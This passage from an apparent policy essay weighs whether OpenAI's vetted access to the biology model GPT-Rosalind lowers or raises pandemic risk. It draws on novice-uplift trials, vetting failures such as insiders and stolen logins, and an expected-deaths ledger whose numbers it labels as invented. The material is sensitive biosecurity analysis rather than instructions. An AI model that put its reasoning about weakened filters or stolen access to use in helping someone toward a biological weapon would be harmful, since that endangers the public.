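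OpenAI could reasonably reply that defenders regain their lead whenever it releases a better model, and that tools built during one lead keep working after it ends. This holds as long as OpenAI stays ahead and gives defenders its newer models promptly.

### Can defenders use a head start?

The best-known reason to doubt that giving defenders access lowers biological risk is RAND's finding that biology currently favors attackers. *Asymmetries in Biosecurity*, by Casey Aveggio and colleagues, reported this in August 2025.

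Suppose 20 viruses could cause an epidemic and developers have vaccines ready for 15 of them. If natural outbreaks are equally likely to involve any of the 20, the vaccines cover 75% of outbreaks. An attacker who knows about the vaccines would pick one of the other five, and the vaccines would give no protection. CEPI's strategy of preparing vaccines for whole virus families therefore protects much better against natural outbreaks than against a well-informed attacker.

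Clean air and good respirators don't have this weakness, because they work against any airborne virus, including one nobody has seen before. But a biology model matters least for these defenses, since an engineer designing a cheaper air filter can use an ordinary model.

GPT-Rosalind could help more with finding the cause of an outbreak. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) argues that AI could help determine whether an outbreak was natural, accidental or deliberate. An attacker who expects investigators to trace the attack has a reason not to try it. RAND also treats public-health preparedness as a form of deterrence, according to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026), which describes nine measures that RAND recommended in August. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues put the same idea in the title of their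 study, *Deterrence by Resilience*. Deterrence should work better on a government, which has something to lose, than on a group that wants to kill people regardless of the consequences.

RAND treats the balance between offense and defense as unsettled. In *AI Implications for Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Defense Policy and Programs*, Hersman, Blackwelder and Parachini (2026) wrote that AI complicates the usual understanding of the two because it can improve detection and crisis response as well as weapons. They listed research questions after five workshops with experts.

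The larger obstacle is that defenses also depend on laboratories, factories and health agencies, as OpenAI concedes in the plan. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a sponsored developer has an 80% chance of building a tool, and the tool then has a 50% chance of passing laboratory tests. If it passes, a health agency has a 30% chance of adopting it and then a 50% chance of acting properly on its results. The chance that all four happen is 6%. If GPT-Rosalind guaranteed that the tool was built, that chance would rise to 7.5%. Doubling the chance of adoption instead would raise it to 12%.

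OpenAI can influence the first of these numbers much more than the others, and President Trump's proposed federal budget cuts could lower the others. This is less of a problem for software tools, such as an improved DNA screener, because they don't have to be manufactured.

### When vetting fails

Some people who should not have access will get it. An impostor may get through the application, someone may steal an approved user's login, or a genuine scientist may turn out to be dangerous.

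Better checks can reduce mistaken approvals. If one applicant in 1,000 is an impostor and OpenAI catches 90% of them, it has about a 10% chance of approving an impostor in 1,000 applications. If it catches 99%, the chance falls to about 1%. Security keys, like those OpenAI already requires from individual cyber users, would prevent many account thefts.

Insiders are harder to screen out because the information on their applications is true. The deadliest biological attack in modern American history was the 2001 anthrax mailings, which killed five people. The U.S. Justice Department concluded in 2010 that Bruce Ivins, a vetted scientist at an Army biodefense laboratory, had mailed the letters. Ivins died before any trial, and some scientists have questioned the evidence.

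A trained insider can also do more with a good answer than a novice can. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that SecureBio judged the model could substantially help some users, including laboratory experts with little computing experience. Many of the biologists OpenAI wants to reach fit that description. SecureBio also found important limits in the model's judgment.

OpenAI relies on several safeguards in case vetting fails. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI argued that severe harm takes a chain of successful steps, so blocking any one of them can prevent it. But trusted access deliberately gives vetted users fewer blocks. SecureBio noted that developers may turn off their automated filters for trusted users, which makes the refusals trained into the model more important.

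The strongest reassurance is that open models are already available. Someone planning an attack could download GLM-5.2 without giving a name. To get GPT-Rosalind, they would have to identify an organization and describe a project, and every question they asked would be recorded unless they had a special privacy arrangement. Few attackers would choose that unless GPT-Rosalind were much better. But the lead over open models that makes early access valuable to defenders would also give attackers a reason to steal that access.

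### How much a model helps a novice

The harm from misuse also depends on how much the model helps. Active Site, a research group in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran the largest published trial of this in a real laboratory, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The trial randomly assigned 153 people with almost no laboratory experience to use either the internet with AI blocked or the internet plus the best models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, with the safety filters off.

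The participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks and no instruction beyond safety and basic AI training. They used a harmless virus common in gene therapy to attempt five tasks that together represent the skills needed to make a virus from a known genetic sequence. The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks.

| | AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Core tasks: researchers' assumption when planning the trial | 40.4% | 18.8% |
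| Core tasks: forecast by experts and superforecasters | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Core tasks: actual result | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Growing cells (one of the core tasks): actual result | 68.8% | 55.3% |

Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks, and so did five of the 76 without it. These numbers are too small to show that AI made no difference. If AI had doubled the odds of success, a trial of this size would have detected the effect only about 36% of the time.

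Hong and colleagues also combined results from all five tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have hindered people or helped them a lot. This analysis deserves less weight than the main result because they chose it after seeing how few people had finished.

The AI group also got further. More of its members completed 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, and they successfully grew cells about six days sooner. But both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single AI model, apparently because watching someone handle cells teaches things that a written answer can't. On the task that required analyzing DNA sequences, the models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and a novice had no way to notice.

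Computer-based tests have had very different results. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared novices with and without AI on eight sets of biology tasks that needed no laboratory. The novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without. Results from experts using only the internet were available for four of the sets, and the novices with AI beat the experts on three of them. The models working alone often beat the novices who were using them.

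The two studies' findings are compatible if AI supplies knowledge much more easily than manual skill. Hong and colleagues suggest that experts benefit more than novices because they can spot a bad answer and ask a better question. GPT-Rosalind might therefore help a trained vaccine developer more than an untrained attacker, which would partly support OpenAI's argument. This difference wouldn't reduce the concern about a trained attacker, however, and the trial didn't include any experts.

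### How much of this still applies?

Models have improved a great deal since the trial ended in August 2025. GPT-6.2 Astra scores about 61% on SecureBio's virology test, nearly three times the expert average. But the 2025 models had already beaten experts on this kind of test, and the people using them still failed in the laboratory, so higher scores are a weak reason to expect novices to succeed now.

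The ways people failed are a better guide to how they would do today. Newer models should make fewer mistakes with DNA sequences, so the AI group might do noticeably better on that task. Novices are probably as clumsy as before, although a model that can identify what went wrong from a photograph of a failed experiment would help them learn faster. In 2025, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image. People have also had another year to get used to asking AI for help.

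The estimate of 1.4 should therefore be treated as a historical figure. Hong and colleagues warn against using it as a worst case, partly because someone could connect a model to automated equipment. Their trial also left out buying materials and setting up a laboratory, which make a real project harder than the tasks it tested.

Newer evidence is less direct. Turner describes a Sequitur Research study that tested GPT-6.2 Astra in simulated laboratory work, with no novice doing the physical steps. Google DeepMind's bioresilience program includes randomized trials of whether Gemini helps would-be attackers, but *Five Things* gives no results from them.

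OpenAI itself accepts that the danger could be lower than it assumes. In July, it wrote that it was treating GPT-5.6 as High as a precaution and that more laboratory studies of uplift "may ultimately change this conclusion".

### A simple ledger

The argument comes down to one subtraction:

**Net change in expected harm = harm added through misuse − harm avoided through better defense**

A negative result means that access makes people safer. *All the numbers in the two scenarios below are invented.*

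The earlier illustration assumed 10,000 users and five cases of misuse a year. If one in 10,000 cases of misuse leads to an attack that would not have happened otherwise, and such an attack kills 100,000 people on average, misuse adds 5 × 1/10,000 × 100,000 = 50 expected deaths a year.

To estimate the benefit, suppose epidemics kill an average of 200,000 people a year, and deaths would fall by 1%, or 2,000 a year, if every health agency adopted the tools that sponsored developers build. If developers would have achieved four fifths of that reduction with other models, access to GPT-Rosalind would prevent the other 400 deaths a year.

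| Expected deaths a year | Scenario A: half of agencies adopt the tools | Scenario B: one agency in 20 adopts them |
|---|---|---|
| Added through misuse | 50 | 50 |
| Avoided through better defense | 200 | 20 |
| Net change | −150 | +30 |

The model, the users and the vetting are the same in both scenarios. Whether the program lowers or raises biological risk depends on how many agencies use the tools. Assuming that each agency contributes equally, the program has no net effect on risk when 12.5% of agencies use them.

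If misuse is more dangerous than this, higher adoption can't make up for it. If one case of misuse in 1,000 led to an attack, misuse would add 500 deaths a year, and even universal adoption would prevent only 400. OpenAI would then have to improve its vetting or weaken the model before access could reduce deaths overall.

If the spread of open models makes attacks more common, the 200,000 deaths a year might become 400,000. Each adopted tool would then save twice as many lives, and the break-even point would fall to 6.25%. This is the strongest form of OpenAI's case, since defense becomes more valuable without GPT-Rosalind becoming any more dangerous. But if open models become as good as GPT-Rosalind, the added benefit and the added risk of giving access to it both shrink toward zero, because defenders and attackers could do the same things without it.

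The net effect also depends on timing, because misuse can begin the day OpenAI opens an account, while a health agency may take years to adopt a tool. If Scenario A's benefits arrived only after three years, the program would have added 150 expected deaths by then, and it would take the fourth year to offset them.

Here, fifty expected deaths a year means a 1-in-2,000 chance each year that 100,000 people die. Comparing expected deaths can't settle whether to accept that chance. Someone could reasonably refuse it even if the program would save more lives than it took on average, while others could argue that refusing leaves more people exposed to the next natural epidemic.

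### Is the danger distant or urgent?

Scientists who think the danger is distant usually cite the practical skill needed to make a weapon. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies past weapons programs, argued in the 2014 book *Barriers to Bioweapons* that a lack of information rarely held them back. Teams needed hands-on experience that is hard to write down, and managers who could get specialists to work together. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists in the 1990s, but its biological attacks failed.

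The Active Site trial supports this view, especially because the forecasters had expected much more success. So does the two pandemic scientists' opinion that GPT-6.2 Astra was poor at combining known ideas creatively.

Kevin Esvelt, the MIT biologist who criticized the gaps in the new DNA-screening policy, has long been among the most worried. In 2022, he warned that thousands of people could eventually be able to release new pandemics, and called for better detection and protective equipment before that happened. On this view, past failures are a poor guide because biology keeps getting cheaper and easier, and a barrier that stops nearly everyone may not be enough because it takes only one success.

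RAND's August roadmap falls between the two. Its lead author told Axios that AI is getting better at biology very quickly but has not yet crossed most of the dangerous thresholds.

The main disagreement is about whether practical skill will remain a barrier. That barrier could weaken if models learn to coach people through experiments, or if automated laboratories run the experiments for them. Neither side can prove its case from the mid-2025 results.

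People who think biological attacks are unlikely should expect almost no harm from misuse of GPT-Rosalind, so for them even one useful tool against natural epidemics would justify giving defenders access through Rosalind Biodefense. They might ask why OpenAI restricts the model at all. The quality of OpenAI's vetting should matter most to people who think the danger is urgent, because they have more reason to want defenses quickly but also more reason to worry that any account could be misused.

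### What OpenAI has measured since June

OpenAI promised in the action plan to find out, at least in part, who is right. It wrote that evaluation "must cover both sides of the ledger", meaning the risk of misuse and the benefit to defenders. It committed to running pilots with experts and measuring real-world impact, and wanted to separate "promising demonstrations from validated progress". It also named outcomes by which its work should be judged, including earlier warning and more effective countermeasures. This was an improvement, since in May it had set no measure of success for the program, but it gave no targets or dates.

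OpenAI's biology evaluations since then mostly measure what models can do. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, published on November 6, introduced BioBasicsBench, a test of 100 routine tasks in which an agent has to interpret raw experimental data, including the messy results that rarely appear in published papers. This is useful because a laboratory assistant needs to be able to interpret failed experiments. A high score would show that a model can help a scientist, but the test doesn't measure whether that help ends outbreaks sooner.

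The figures OpenAI gave for the CDC's literature reviews come closer to measuring an outcome, but they are for OpenAI's general tools and mainly measure speed. An outcome for the program would be something like how many days earlier a real warning came because of a sponsored tool.

There are more numbers on the risk side, but OpenAI has changed the thresholds it uses to interpret them. In June, its threshold for concern about GPT-Rosalind-5.5 was a score of 50% on protein binding or 80% on DNA design. Five weeks later, the GPT-5.6 card set those thresholds at 30% and 90%, citing a survey of 20 experts. Surveying experts is better than guessing, and no model was close to either protein-binding threshold. Still, the "shared benchmarks" OpenAI also promised will need thresholds that stay the same long enough for others to use them.

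A larger version of the Active Site trial could test how much AI helps both novices and defenders. One part would repeat the original comparison with novices and current models. It would need about 320 people in each group, roughly four times as many as before, to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from the internet group's 6.6% success rate. The other part would give trained scientists a defensive task, such as working out why a diagnostic test had stopped detecting a virus. Half would use GPT-Rosalind and half the best open-weight model, to measure how much the restricted model adds for the people it is meant to help.
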